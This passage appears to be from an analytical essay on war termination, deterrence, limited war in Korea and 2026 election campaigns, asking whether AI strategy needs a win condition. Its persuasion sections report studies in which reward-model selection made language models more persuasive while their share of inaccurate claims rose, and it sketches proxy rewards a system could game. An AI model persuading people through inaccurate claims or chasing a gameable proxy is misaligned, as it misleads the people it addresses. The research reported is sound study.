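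The number of days of battle helped predict the end of a war, although the relationship was uneven. Unexpectedly large victories and lopsided casualty rates had no clear effect. Wars were less likely to end while the side that started them was winning more battles than it lost, and more likely to end when it was losing. This pattern fits a government that attacks because it is optimistic and keeps fighting as long as the results support its optimism. Together, the factors Ramsay measured explained only about a fifth of the variation. The data mostly cover wars involving Western powers or Israel, and they omit naval battles, so the Russo-Japanese War ends at Mukden instead of Tsushima.

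Weisiger (2016), in *Learning from the Battlefield*, also found evidence that governments learn from fighting. Settlement became more likely after more extensive fighting, and governments were more willing to make concessions when their battlefield results had worsened. A short burst of intense fighting did not have the same effect.

Learning explains the worst wars less well. Weisiger, in *Logics of War*, combined statistics on two centuries of interstate wars with nine case studies. Leaders who expect an easy victory usually discover their mistake quickly and with fairly few deaths. Wars become most destructive when a government believes its enemy will not keep any settlement. In one case, the war of 1864–1870, Paraguay fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay, and a larger share of the population died than in any other modern war. The three allies had agreed by treaty not to stop until they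 had overthrown Paraguay's ruler.

Dan Reiter reached a similar conclusion in *How Wars End* (2009), which examines more than twenty wartime decisions about peace terms, from the American Civil War to Korea. Defeats did not reliably make governments lower their demands. After France fell in 1940, Britain's military prospects were dreadful, but it refused to seek terms, largely because its leaders did not expect Hitler to honour them. Most of Reiter's cases are from very large wars, where distrust may matter more than in a border clash.

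Negotiation is also a weaker sign of peace than many learning models imply. In those models, governments exchange offers between battles and lose nothing by doing so. Min found 189 attempts at negotiation in 92 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003, but only 49 of those attempts led directly to an end of the fighting. Some wars had no talks. In *Talking While Fighting*, Min (2020) used daily data to show that talks became more frequent after 1945 but much less useful for predicting when a war would end.

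Governments sometimes negotiate without wanting an agreement. They may want to delay, or to satisfy outsiders who are pressing for peace. Min finds that insincere talks are most likely when outside pressure is strong and the fighting is indecisive. An offer made in those conditions reveals little about what a government would accept.

### The aims of Russia and Ukraine

In December 2021 Russia demanded that NATO rule out admitting Ukraine and withdraw its forces from the countries that had joined since 1997. Putin later called the West's refusal his main reason for invading in February 2022, according to ABC News' *Russia dusts off its prewar demands* (2026). When the invasion began, he also spoke of "demilitarising" and "denazifying" Ukraine, and said that he did not plan to occupy it. Both sides' aims have changed considerably since then.

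| | Russia | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | Keep Ukraine out of NATO, disarm it and remove its supposed "Nazis" | Survive as a state; it offers neutrality in return for security guarantees |
| Late 2022 | Annex Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson, including land it does not hold | Recover all the territory within its 1991 borders, with reparations and trials |
| 2025 | Recognition of the annexations, permanent neutrality, no foreign troops and a limited Ukrainian army | A full ceasefire first, followed by talks |
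| November 2026 | All four regions, together with the old demands about NATO | A freeze on the current front line, no recognition of Russian ownership and protection from another attack |

Ukraine's territorial demands have shrunk since its 2023 counteroffensive failed to recover much land, as a bargaining model would predict. NV's *'Russia has not occupied 25% of Ukraine'* (2026) reports that by October 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy was willing to stop fighting along a line that left Russia with 19.3% of the country.

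Russia's demands are harder to explain. It added the four regions after failing to take Kyiv, and it still claims parts of them that its army has not captured. According to *Putin's Ukraine peace plan* (Averre, 2026), Putin told American envoys on 12 November 2026 that he would accept only Russia's "state border", by which Moscow means all four regions. Averre cites an estimate that Russia had suffered 1.4 million casualties by June.

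### Why they had not settled

Optimism helps explain how the war began, since Russia expected to take Kyiv quickly. Nearly five years of fighting should have corrected much of that error, but the two sides still describe their prospects very differently. According to Averre, the Kremlin warns that Russia will keep advancing and that peace terms will get worse for Ukraine the longer it resists. Yet Ukraine has retaken some ground this year. Zoria (2026) reports in *Ukraine's president is ready to freeze the war where it stands* that, according to Zelenskyy, Russia wants another 6,000 square kilometres, about 1% of Ukraine, and would lose a million troops taking them.

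They even disagree about where the front is now. At talks in Abu Dhabi in November, Russia claimed to hold land in Donbas (Donetsk and Luhansk) that Ukraine says it controls. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Russia claimed in Abu Dhabi to hold Donbas land Ukraine controls* that Zelenskyy said the Americans had confirmed Ukraine's account. If so, the Russian negotiators were either bluffing or misinformed by their own army.

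Distrust explains more of Ukraine's position. YAC News' *Ukraine rejected U.S. demand to surrender Donbas for NATO-like guarantees* (2026) reports that Ukraine refused an American request to give up the rest of Donbas in return for guarantees similar to those of NATO members. YAC News' *U.S. sought Donbas withdrawal for NATO seat, Zelenskyy says* (2026) reports that Zelenskyy said American negotiators had also asked whether Ukraine would leave Donbas in return for NATO membership itself, although Secretary of State Marco Rubio privately called membership unrealistic. Ukraine would have had to give up defences it had spent years building in return for a promise that Rubio doubted.

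Putin also rejects any European troops in Ukraine after the war, which deepens the problem because their presence would make it riskier for Russia to break a settlement. Nor can Ukraine be sure that Donbas would be the last demand. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, believes that Putin wants at least Crimea and eight other regions, NV reports. According to *Slow to Learn*, fighting may not resolve this kind of uncertainty.

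Ukraine has offered to freeze the front, so a commitment problem on its side doesn't explain why there has been no freeze. In October Zelenskyy even said he would freeze the front first and ask his partners for guarantees afterwards, according to *Зеленський*, a report by Радіо Свобода, Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service. Russia refuses, and Putin said that month that he wanted a final settlement, not a pause in the fighting, according to Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026). He may be refusing because he fears Ukraine would use a pause to rearm or because he expects to take more land, and we can't tell which from his public statements.

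Both governments also say they can't trade the land. Putin calls it "historical Russia", while a source close to Zelenskyy's office told Meduza that Ukraine does not give up its territories. But a freeze without recognition would divide control of the land and leave its ownership unresolved, so compromise is possible in practice. Domestic politics may be a greater obstacle for Putin. h.ua's *ЗМІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news digest, cites a source close to the Kremlin who suggested that he could present gaining the rest of Donbas as a victory to Russians. That would fit Goemans's theory, but the source is anonymous, and outsiders can't tell how dangerous a lesser result would be for Putin.

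Distrust is therefore the best explanation for Ukraine's refusal to exchange land for promises. Russia's refusal to freeze the front could come from optimism, distrust or fear of the reaction at home, and the available evidence doesn't show which. The talks may not help much, because they are taking place under American pressure while the fighting is indecisive, and Min finds insincere negotiation most likely under those conditions.

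### Payoffs without a referee

In the bargaining model, each side's payoff is its share of the prize minus its costs. A programmer could write that down and train a system on simulated negotiations. A war can therefore have payoffs even though it has no win condition. It has no referee who can stop it and award the shares.

In the worked example, the province stayed the same size throughout, and a split of 0.55 became acceptable only because both sides had changed their minds about how the war would go. Checkmate, by contrast, ends a game of chess whatever the players believe. Even an accepted split is worth 0.55 to A only if B keeps to it, and A may not find out for years whether B will.

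The players therefore help determine the final score. A strategist can improve it without taking any ground, by changing what the enemy expects or by making a promise easier to believe. To score such a move, a simulator would need a model of how the enemy forms its beliefs and when it keeps its word. If that model were wrong, a system trained in the simulator would learn to persuade the simulated enemy in ways that might not work on a real one.

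## Deterrence and limited war

Before any fighting starts, a government can also change what an enemy expects. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that a theory of deterrence would be a theory of the skilful non-use of military force. He described deterrence as persuading a potential enemy that avoiding certain actions is in its own interest.

### Threats that prevent and threats that compel

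In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling distinguished deterrence from compellence, his word for a threat intended to make an adversary do something. A government deters by drawing a line, threatening to respond if anyone crosses it, and waiting, hoping never to have to act. To compel, it usually has to act first, and it must set a deadline and make clear how much it wants. Washington's demand in 2026 that Iran reopen the Strait of Hormuz was an example of compellence.

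The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 involved both deterrence and compellence. The United States warned the Soviet Union against putting missiles in Cuba, and the warning failed. President Kennedy then had to compel their removal, starting with a naval blockade. When the missiles left, the Soviet Union had visibly complied, and it could hardly claim that it had been about to remove them anyway. Because compliance is visible, researchers can count how often compellence succeeds. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, cites a review of five studies which concluded that it succeeds only about 35% of the time.

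Either kind of threat needs a matching assurance. "One more step and I shoot" works only if stopping brings safety, and an enemy that expects an attack whatever it does has a reason to strike first.

In 1977, the political scientist Patrick Morgan further divided deterrence into general and immediate types. In general deterrence, as Morgan defines it in *General deterrence* (2003), one side would consider attacking if a suitable occasion arose, but the other side's forces and warnings keep it from getting beyond preliminary thoughts. Immediate deterrence is the attempt to stop a particular challenge that is already under way. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2024) point out that general deterrence has failed by the time a crisis erupts.

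A simple calculation shows when a threat should work. Suppose a challenger gains *G* if the defender gives way and loses *L* if it fights, and believes that it will fight with probability *r*. Attacking pays if

(1 − *r*) · *G* > *r* · *L*,

which means that *r* must be below *G*/(*G* + *L*). A challenger that stands to gain 10 and lose 90 should stay at home once it sees more than a 10% chance of resistance. This is why a nuclear threat may deter even when few people believe it. A challenger that values the prize at 90 will attack unless it thinks resistance is more likely than not.

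### Successes that leave no trace

When deterrence succeeds, no attack occurs, but the same is true when no one was planning one. Quackenbush notes in *Deterrence theory* (2010) that deterrence is relevant only where a state wants to change the status quo, and outsiders often cannot tell whether it does.

Let *w* be the chance that a rival would attack in a given year if it faced no threat, and *s* the chance that the threat stops it. The chance of an attack is then

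*w* · (1 − *s*).

Suppose history suggests that the chance of an attack is about 1% a year. We can't tell from a count of attacks whether the rival wants to attack in only one year in a hundred and the threat does nothing (*w* = 1%, *s* = 0), or whether it wants to attack every other year and the threat stops it 98% of the time (*w* = 50%, *s* = 98%).

Even with complete Soviet archives, historians might not be able to tell whether NATO's threat worked. Schelling observed that if a threat is in place before anyone contemplates the forbidden act, no one may ever need to decide against it. The archives might therefore contain no such decision for historians to find.

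Studying only crises can also make deterrence look less successful than it is. Suppose 100 states would attack if nobody threatened them. A threat deters 90 before a crisis begins. The other ten challenge the defender anyway, and two back down when it repeats the threat. A researcher who looks only at the ten crises finds a success rate of 20%. The true rate is 92%, because the threat stopped 92 of the 100 states.

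The correction depends on knowing that the silent 90 wanted to attack, which the ten crises cannot show. If only 30 of them did, the threat stopped 32 of 40 would-be attackers, or 80%. If none did, it stopped 2 of 10, and the original 20% was correct.

### The argument over the record

In *What Makes Deterrence Work?* (1984), Paul Huth and Bruce Russett examined 54 cases from 1900 to 1980 in which a defender tried to protect another country. Deterrence succeeded more often when the defender had close economic and political ties with that country and when the local military balance favoured the defender. Formal alliances were not systematically associated with success. In a later list of 58 cases of immediate deterrence, they counted 34, almost 60%, as successes.

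Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reached a very different result from much the same history. According to Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, they accepted only ten of the cases as real attempts at deterrence, and at most two of those as successes. They discarded most of the others because they found too little evidence that the challenger seriously meant to attack or that the defender meant to fight. In *Deterrence*, Lebow and Stein (1990) argue that researchers have paid too little attention to how hard it is to identify successes and infer a challenger's intentions.

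The two pairs agreed on the definition of success but not on what counts as evidence of intent. Lebow and Stein cite histories that treat Soviet pressure on Turkey in 1946 as purely diplomatic. In *Testing Deterrence Theory*, Huth and Russett (1990) reply that British intelligence reported Soviet troop movements consistent with a possible attack. They also object that keeping only "serious" attackers biases the sample. That objection is strong, because governments that have firmly decided on war are the hardest to stop. But their own approach has the opposite weakness, because troop movements may be a bluff, and a government that was bluffing and then withdrew would be counted as successfully deterred.

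In *Rational Deterrence Theory and Comparative Case Studies*, Achen and Snidal (1989) challenged the claim that case studies of crises refute rational deterrence theory. They valued the studies as history but argued that a sample made up of failures of general deterrence cannot show how often such deterrence succeeds.

Fearon took the selection argument further. Selection can reverse the apparent effect of a credible threat as well as lower the success rate. Suppose the break-even points of 100 potential challengers range evenly from 0 to 100%:

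| | Firm defender | Doubtful defender |
|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that it will fight | 70% | 10% |
| Challengers that come forward | 30 | 90 |
| Expected chance after it repeats its threat | 80% | 50% |
| Challengers that then back down | 10 (33%) | 40 (44%) |
| Attacks | 20 | 50 |

A firm defender suffers far fewer attacks, but its threats fail more often in the crises that do occur, because only very determined challengers confront it. A researcher who compared only crises would wrongly conclude that credibility weakens deterrence.

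Fearon finds this pattern in two German crises. In July 1914 the German chancellor thought Russia was about as likely as not to fight, and he backed Austria against Serbia anyway. Russia's mobilisation was a credible threat, but Germany had already accepted the risk of war. In 1903 Germany was using gunboats to collect debts from Venezuela and did not expect the United States to resist. Theodore Roosevelt concentrated a fleet in the Caribbean, and Germany accepted arbitration, though it's doubtful that Roosevelt would have gone to war.

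Some statistical evidence supports this too. *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (Fearon 1994) reanalyzed Huth and Russett's data. Alliances and geographical closeness made a defender more likely to fight for the threatened country, but immediate deterrence failed more often where they existed. Defenders that supplied arms were less likely to fight, yet deterrence succeeded more often in those cases. Trade did not fit this pattern, since it was associated with both fighting and success. Lebow and Stein instead attribute the many failures to strongly motivated leaders who misjudge or ignore warnings. The failures alone cannot show whether those leaders misjudged the danger or accepted it.

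Some cases cannot be coded cleanly as successes or failures of deterrence. In 1938 Hitler wanted to attack Czechoslovakia but did not, partly because Britain and France might fight. But they also gave him the Sudetenland, the country's largely German-speaking borderlands, at Munich. Fearon concludes that they prevented an attack through both deterrence and concession.

Later researchers improved the data without ending the dispute. Huth, Gelpi and Bennett (1993) found considerable support for deterrence theory in 97 encounters between great powers from 1816 to 1984. Danilovic's *Conceptual and selection bias issues in deterrence* (2001) compiled new cases for 1895–1985, added compromise as a middle outcome and tried to correct for selection. Alliances were a more reliable predictor in that study, whereas Huth and Russett had found no systematic link. *Practicing Coercion* reanalysed both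 sides' cases and found that Lebow and Stein's data supported the theory's core claims better than its supporters' data did. It also concluded that historical records alone were unlikely to settle the dispute.

Huth and Russett could show that outcomes in visible crises follow some regular patterns, and Lebow and Stein could show that threats rarely stop a challenger who clearly intends to attack. Neither pair could estimate how often deterrence works overall, because they studied only crises, and the later data sets have the same limitation.

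### Korea and what counted as winning

Enemies who are fighting may still want to keep the war small. In a limited war, governments hold back weapons or leave targets alone, and this restraint is one of their aims. Schelling compared limited war to a labor strike. A successful strike does not ruin the employer, and it may never take place.

North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. Schelling suggests that the attackers may have hoped to stay below the threshold at which the United States would respond. The United States did respond, and on 29 June Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that its sole purpose was to restore South Korea to its position before the invasion. This was close to a win condition, since success could be judged by whether the old border at the 38th parallel was restored.

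In September General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations force, landed troops at Inchon, behind the North Korean army, which soon collapsed. The original aim was now within reach, but success had made a larger one seem easy to achieve. President Truman had approved operations north of the parallel on condition that neither China nor the Soviet Union intervened or threatened to. On 3 October the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told India's ambassador that China would enter the war if American troops crossed the parallel. American officials largely dismissed this as a bluff, partly because they distrusted the ambassador. Four days later the UN General Assembly called for a unified, independent and democratic Korea, and American troops were soon advancing through the North.

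Zhou's deterrent threat failed even though he meant it. China could have made the threat more convincing by displaying its troops, but it hid them to keep the advantage of surprise, much as Japan had concealed its strength from Russia in 1904. In late November about 300,000 Chinese soldiers attacked and drove the UN force back south of Seoul. By spring 1951 the front was near the parallel again. Washington still wanted a unified Korea but would no longer fight for one, and it returned to something like its first aim.

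MacArthur rejected this. He wanted to bomb bases in China, blockade its coast and use Chinese Nationalist troops from Taiwan. "There is no substitute for victory," he wrote in a letter that a Republican leader read out in Congress on 5 April. Truman dismissed him six days later and told the public that the United States was trying to prevent a third world war. MacArthur thought winning meant defeating the enemy's army, while Truman thought it meant that South Korea survived and the war did not spread.

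MacArthur and the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed about whether his plan could lead to a world war. MacArthur thought that nothing the Americans did to China would bring the Soviet Union into the war, while the Joint Chiefs thought it might. Suppose, for illustration, that a unified Korea is worth 10 and a world war is a loss of 1,000. If MacArthur's plan raised the chance of unification by 50 percentage points, that gain would be worth 5, so the plan would make sense only if it raised the chance of a world war by less than half a percentage point. The two sides also disagreed about the value of the outcomes, because MacArthur thought that stopping short would reward aggression and lead to worse wars elsewhere.

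Truman wanted his restraint to prevent a world war, and none followed. That did not settle the argument, because the danger may have been small all along.

Both sides held back in the Korean War. The Americans mostly left Chinese bases across the Yalu river alone, and their enemies did not bomb American bases in Japan. China called its soldiers "volunteers", which Schelling describes as sneaking under the fence instead of climbing over it. Soviet pilots flew in Chinese or North Korean markings, and American officials who knew about it kept quiet. The war was hardly limited for Koreans, whose whole country was at stake.

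Armistice talks began in July 1951 and lasted two years. They stalled mainly over prisoners, because Truman insisted that captured soldiers could refuse to go home, an aim nobody had in June 1950. Nearly half of all American casualties came after the talks started. The armistice of July 1953 left a border close to the old one. The United States had won by the standard Acheson set in June 1950, but not by the one the General Assembly set that October.

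### What a learning system would see

North Korea has not invaded again, and American troops have stayed in the South. Suppose engineers trained a system to manage such a standoff and rewarded it for each year of peace, minus the cost of the armed forces. The system would earn the same reward whether the threat had prevented an invasion or the North had no wish to invade. Cutting the army would raise the reward at once, and further cuts would keep raising it until one of them led to an invasion. A government cannot let a system learn from such a failure the way a chess program learns from lost games.

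Wars between nuclear powers are also too rare to learn from. Suppose one policy carries a 1% annual risk of nuclear war and another carries a 0.5% risk. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for 80 years, slightly longer than at least two states have had nuclear weapons, is about 45% under the first policy and 67% under the second. Eighty years without nuclear war would therefore be only weak evidence for the safer policy, even though that policy halves the annual risk.

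To judge a threat, the system would have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. AlphaZero could make such comparisons because it could play different moves from the same position. A simulator could allow the same comparison for crises. A causal model, which represents how each side's choices affect the other's, can use history to estimate what would have happened. Signorino and Tarar (2006) built a statistical model from the deterrence game and fitted it to past cases. They used it to examine how the balance of forces mattered in particular crises, including the Soviet-Japanese dispute over Manchukuo in 1937–38. They found that many factors do not steadily raise or steadily lower the chance of war as they increase, although standard statistical methods assume they do.

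Such models help most in crises, where there are data. They also need to represent correctly how states decide. *Strategy and Selection in International Relations* (Signorino 2002) examines what goes wrong when a model corrects for selection but ignores that each side anticipates the other.

General deterrence is harder to simulate. A programmer could build one simulator in which the rival rarely wants to attack and deterrent threats have no effect, and another in which the rival is aggressive and threats nearly always work. Both could reproduce the same history of attacks, but a system would learn to disarm in the first and never to disarm in the second. More computing power would not show which simulator was right. Language models can play the rival, as they have in simulated nuclear crises, but their choices are weak evidence of what a real government would do.

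Other evidence can narrow the range. Border probes happen much more often than wars, and a rival's response to them reveals something about its intentions. Archives sometimes help too. Soviet documents show that Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion in 1949 and agreed in 1950, partly because he had come to think American intervention less likely. This suggests a clearer American commitment might have deterred the invasion. Engineers could also train a system against many simulated rivals and choose a policy that performs reasonably well against all of them, though someone would have to decide which rivals to include and how to weight them.

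Deterrence therefore gives more support to the weak reading than to the strong reading of the claim that AI needs a win condition. Its aim can be fairly clear: to prevent an attack while keeping the burden bearable. But AI systems and human strategists both lack evidence about which policies achieve that aim. An AI system might become better at deterrence than human strategists without anyone being able to show it.

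## Election campaigns as contests with a legal winner

The law sets the date of an election, officials count the votes, and a rule known beforehand determines the winner. Robinson (2026) reports in *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results* that in the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026, the Democrats won the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and the House of Representatives by 259 to 173. If AI struggles with strategy because most of war and politics lacks a win condition, it should do better at election campaigns, which have one.

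### Winning with fewer votes

The rule for choosing the winner determines what a campaign should aim for, which may not be the most votes. Suppose a country has three districts with 100 voters each, and the party that wins two of them governs.

| | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 51 | 51 | 20 | 122 |
| Party B | 49 | 49 | 80 | 178 |

Party A governs with 41% of the vote. If B changes the minds of two A voters in District 1, it wins that seat and the election. If it wins over all 20 of A's voters in District 3, it gains nothing. A campaign should therefore value an extra vote at

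(chance that it changes who wins the district) × (chance that the district changes who governs).

A learning system rewarded for B's total vote would seek votes wherever they were easiest to win, so it could increase B's lead in the total vote and B could still lose the election.

American presidential elections work similarly, because nearly every state gives all its electors to the candidate who wins the state. Donald Trump won in 2016 with about 2.9 million fewer votes than Hillary Clinton. He said afterwards that if the national popular vote had decided the election, he would have campaigned in California, Florida and New York.

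### One result every few years

Campaigns can learn little from wins and losses about which tactics work, even though the rule for deciding the winner is clear. Suppose a new tactic raises a candidate's chance of winning a close race from 50% to 52%. A party would have to try the tactic in about 4,900 close races to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard. If there were 50 close House races every two years, that would take almost two centuries.

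Campaigns therefore work on things they can measure sooner, such as how an advertisement changes survey answers, how many supporters turn out and how much money they raise. These are proxy measures, so Goodhart's law applies to them. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* suggests, while admitting that this is speculation, that the AI videos in the Pratt campaign for mayor of Los Angeles mainly helped the campaign spread among online influencers who already supported Pratt. That can bring in donations and followers, but followers in other cities can't vote in Los Angeles.

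Getting a supporter to the polls adds one vote to a candidate's margin, while converting an opponent's voter adds two (Scholars Strategy Network, 2017). But conversion is much harder. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments and added nine new ones. In these experiments, a campaign contacts a random part of a list of voters and later compares their choices with those of the rest. The paper's best estimate of the effect of campaign contact on whom Americans vote for in a general election was zero.

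They found two exceptions. Contact long before an election could change people's minds, but the effect faded. Campaigns could also persuade voters when the opponent held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign worked hard to identify persuadable voters. The evidence on television and online advertising was thinner than that on personal contact.

Although the average effect is zero, a campaign can learn which voters respond to its visits. The canvassing group Working America did this through early experiments, and the voters it identified remained persuadable until election day. Scholars Strategy Network reports that in one state, choosing whom to visit this way brought in 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than relying on polls, experience and intuition.

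Campaigns also test their advertisements, usually by showing them to a random part of a survey sample. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed an archive of 146 such experiments from 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements by 51 campaigns and more than 500,000 respondents. The archive included every test, so the findings were not skewed by campaigns publishing only their successes.

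It was hard to predict which advertisements would persuade people, so testing helped, but mostly for rich campaigns, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024). The benefit of testing grows with the amount a campaign spends on advertising. In a hypothetical example, if a test finds an advertisement that works twice as well as the average one, a campaign that spends $50 million showing it gains the equivalent of another $50 million of advertising. A campaign that spends $50,000 gains only $50,000, which may be less than the test cost.

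### Training a system to persuade

Researchers can use survey tests to train AI because the tests give a quick, repeatable score, unlike election results. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final ratings between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

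Their most direct attempt at optimisation used a reward model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations in which they had recorded how far people's opinions moved. It used the conversation so far to predict how far the person's opinion would move. At each turn of a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one the reward model scored highest.

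Among models whose code and weights anyone can download, using a reward model to choose replies added 2.3 points to the average effect. It raised the effect of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, matching a far larger commercial model. The reward model improved commercial models by only 0.6 points, possibly because their replies varied less. Training models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations added almost nothing.

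Along with this gain, the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points in the downloadable models. The researchers estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive features would move opinions by 15.9 points, but about 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average across the study. The falsehoods were probably a by-product, since one model told to make up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models persuaded people mainly by giving them many claims, and inaccurate claims did not lower the score.

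This was a limited kind of reward-driven learning, since the reward model selected among replies without changing the model that generated them. But it made the system better at shifting the researchers' chosen measure.

### Better than professional persuaders

Newer models can be more persuasive than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

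The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from writing more and faster, and much less from finding better things to say. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

In a separate experiment, people who had talked with AI or with a canvasser could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21% of the bonus, more than three times the canvassers' effect. This comes close to testing Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interest. But giving up part of £1 is a small sacrifice, and donors may well have felt they were acting on their own values.

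Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbot persuasion during the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and a Massachusetts vote on psychedelic drugs. Three to five rounds of conversation shifted candidate preferences and voting intentions by more than political advertising typically does, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. According to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, the American experiment had more than 2,000 participants, and a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her in about six minutes.

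### From survey answers to votes

These experiments measured what people said, but a campaign needs people to vote. Changing opinions and getting people to act may require different methods. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after talking with an AI model. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

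The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it was the worst of eight strategies for getting them to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the cause, while signatures came mostly from those who did. A system trained to change survey answers could therefore learn the wrong approach for a campaign that mainly needs its own supporters to vote. One experiment compared only 15 versions of the AI and the other only eight, so they can't rule out a moderate link between changing opinions and changing behaviour.

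Persuasion also fades. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later and found that AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. A campaign that persuades voters in spring would have to persuade many of them again in autumn.

Even a persuasive system needs people who are willing to talk to it, and participants in these studies were paid for their time. In Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, a group aligned with the Democrats hired the company Convos to send AI-assisted text messages to more than a million voters. Just over 10,000 conversations resulted, or about one for every hundred voters (Deseret News, 2026). *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports similar results for another company, whose 2.5 million messages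 produced 20,000 to 30,000 conversations.

If every 100 conversations in Wisconsin had added four votes to the candidate's margin, the total would have been about 400 votes from a million people. An effect of that size can matter only in an extremely close race, such as Florida's in 2000, which decided the presidential election by 537 votes. The true effect may have been larger or smaller, since people who reply to a campaign's text are unlikely to be typical voters. The companies count conversations, which is easier than finding out how people voted.

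### AI in the 2026 midterms

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that by October a growing number of campaigns were using chatbots to text voters. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used them despite being "personally pretty against AI". The chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about, and that record may be as useful to a campaign as persuading voters.

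Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 election cycle (Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Groups affiliated with the Republicans produced 90% of the advertisements, but the Republicans lost both houses of Congress. NPR concluded that the advertisements had not swayed voters (Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). Groups that wanted faster AI development also struggled to turn their spending into wins (Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*).

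The defeat is poor evidence that the advertisements failed. The Republicans might have done worse without them, and one national election isn't enough to separate the effect of AI from that of an unpopular war. A campaign could measure the advertisements' effect by showing them in randomly chosen places and comparing the votes there with votes elsewhere.

Election campaigns have a clear rule about who won, as chess does, but very few results to learn from. Experiments that trained chatbots to persuade had no winner, but they measured movement on a 100-point scale many times, and that was enough to improve the system. Reward-driven learning therefore doesn't need a win condition as long as it has a fixed target that someone can measure often. The experiments leave open whether AI can learn campaign strategy, because none of them rewarded a system for choosing which seats to contest or what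 to promise.

### Fighting over the map

Parties can also try to change the rule before the contest. In the three-district example, a new map could split Party A's voters 41, 41 and 40 among the districts. Party B would then win every seat without any voter changing their mind.

American states normally redraw their congressional districts once a decade, after the census. In 2025 Trump pressed Republican states to redraw them early. According to Cameron's *Why Republican redistricting flopped* (2026), Texas, Florida and several other states adopted maps that favoured Republicans, and California answered with one that favoured Democrats. Ohio and Utah got new maps for other reasons, Ohio because its constitution required one and Utah after a court ruling.

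Observers disagreed about who won. In June, ABC News declared the Republicans the winners in *Republicans won the redistricting battle* (2026). The day after the election, Cameron judged that their effort had failed, because they had hoped for more than a dozen extra seats and had lost all nine of the competitive districts they had redrawn. Two weeks later, Rakich found that the new maps had still won them more seats than they would otherwise have had (*Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, 2026).

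The verdicts differ mostly because they are based on different comparisons. Cameron's nine districts were those that forecasters rated as toss-ups or as favouring the Democrats, so they leave out redrawn seats that Republicans expected to hold easily. Rakich's comparison is the one that matters for judging whether redrawing was a good strategy, but it requires estimating how people would have voted under the old maps. Rakich also allows for exceptions, and thinks that North Carolina's map may have backfired. This can happen when a party spreads its voters thinly to win more seats, as Party A did in Districts 1 and 2, where a shift of two voters in each district would have made it lose both.

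### Refusing a result

An official election result also needs people to accept it. Trump never accepted his defeat in 2020, and on 6 January 2021 his supporters stormed the Capitol while Congress was confirming the result. The transfer of power went ahead because courts, state officials and enough members of Congress followed the rules for deciding the winner.

The refusals in 2026 were weaker. The day after the election, an Arizona county official told fellow Republicans that election denial had to stop (News From The States, *Election denialism losing steam as Trump flip flops on accepting midterm results*, 2026). Republicans in six Colorado counties refused to certify the results, but according to Robinson, this changed nothing because the secretary of state had already certified the statewide election on 27 November.

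Republicans in Boulder County who refused to certify an election objected that the state's audit covered only races won by wide margins and that they could not check things like signatures and software. Such an audit compares a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count, so it doesn't test every part of an election. But David Brown, one of the Republicans who refused, said he was not claiming evidence of wrongdoing. The party treated certification as a statement of confidence, but the state could legally declare a winner without it.

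### What a victory permits

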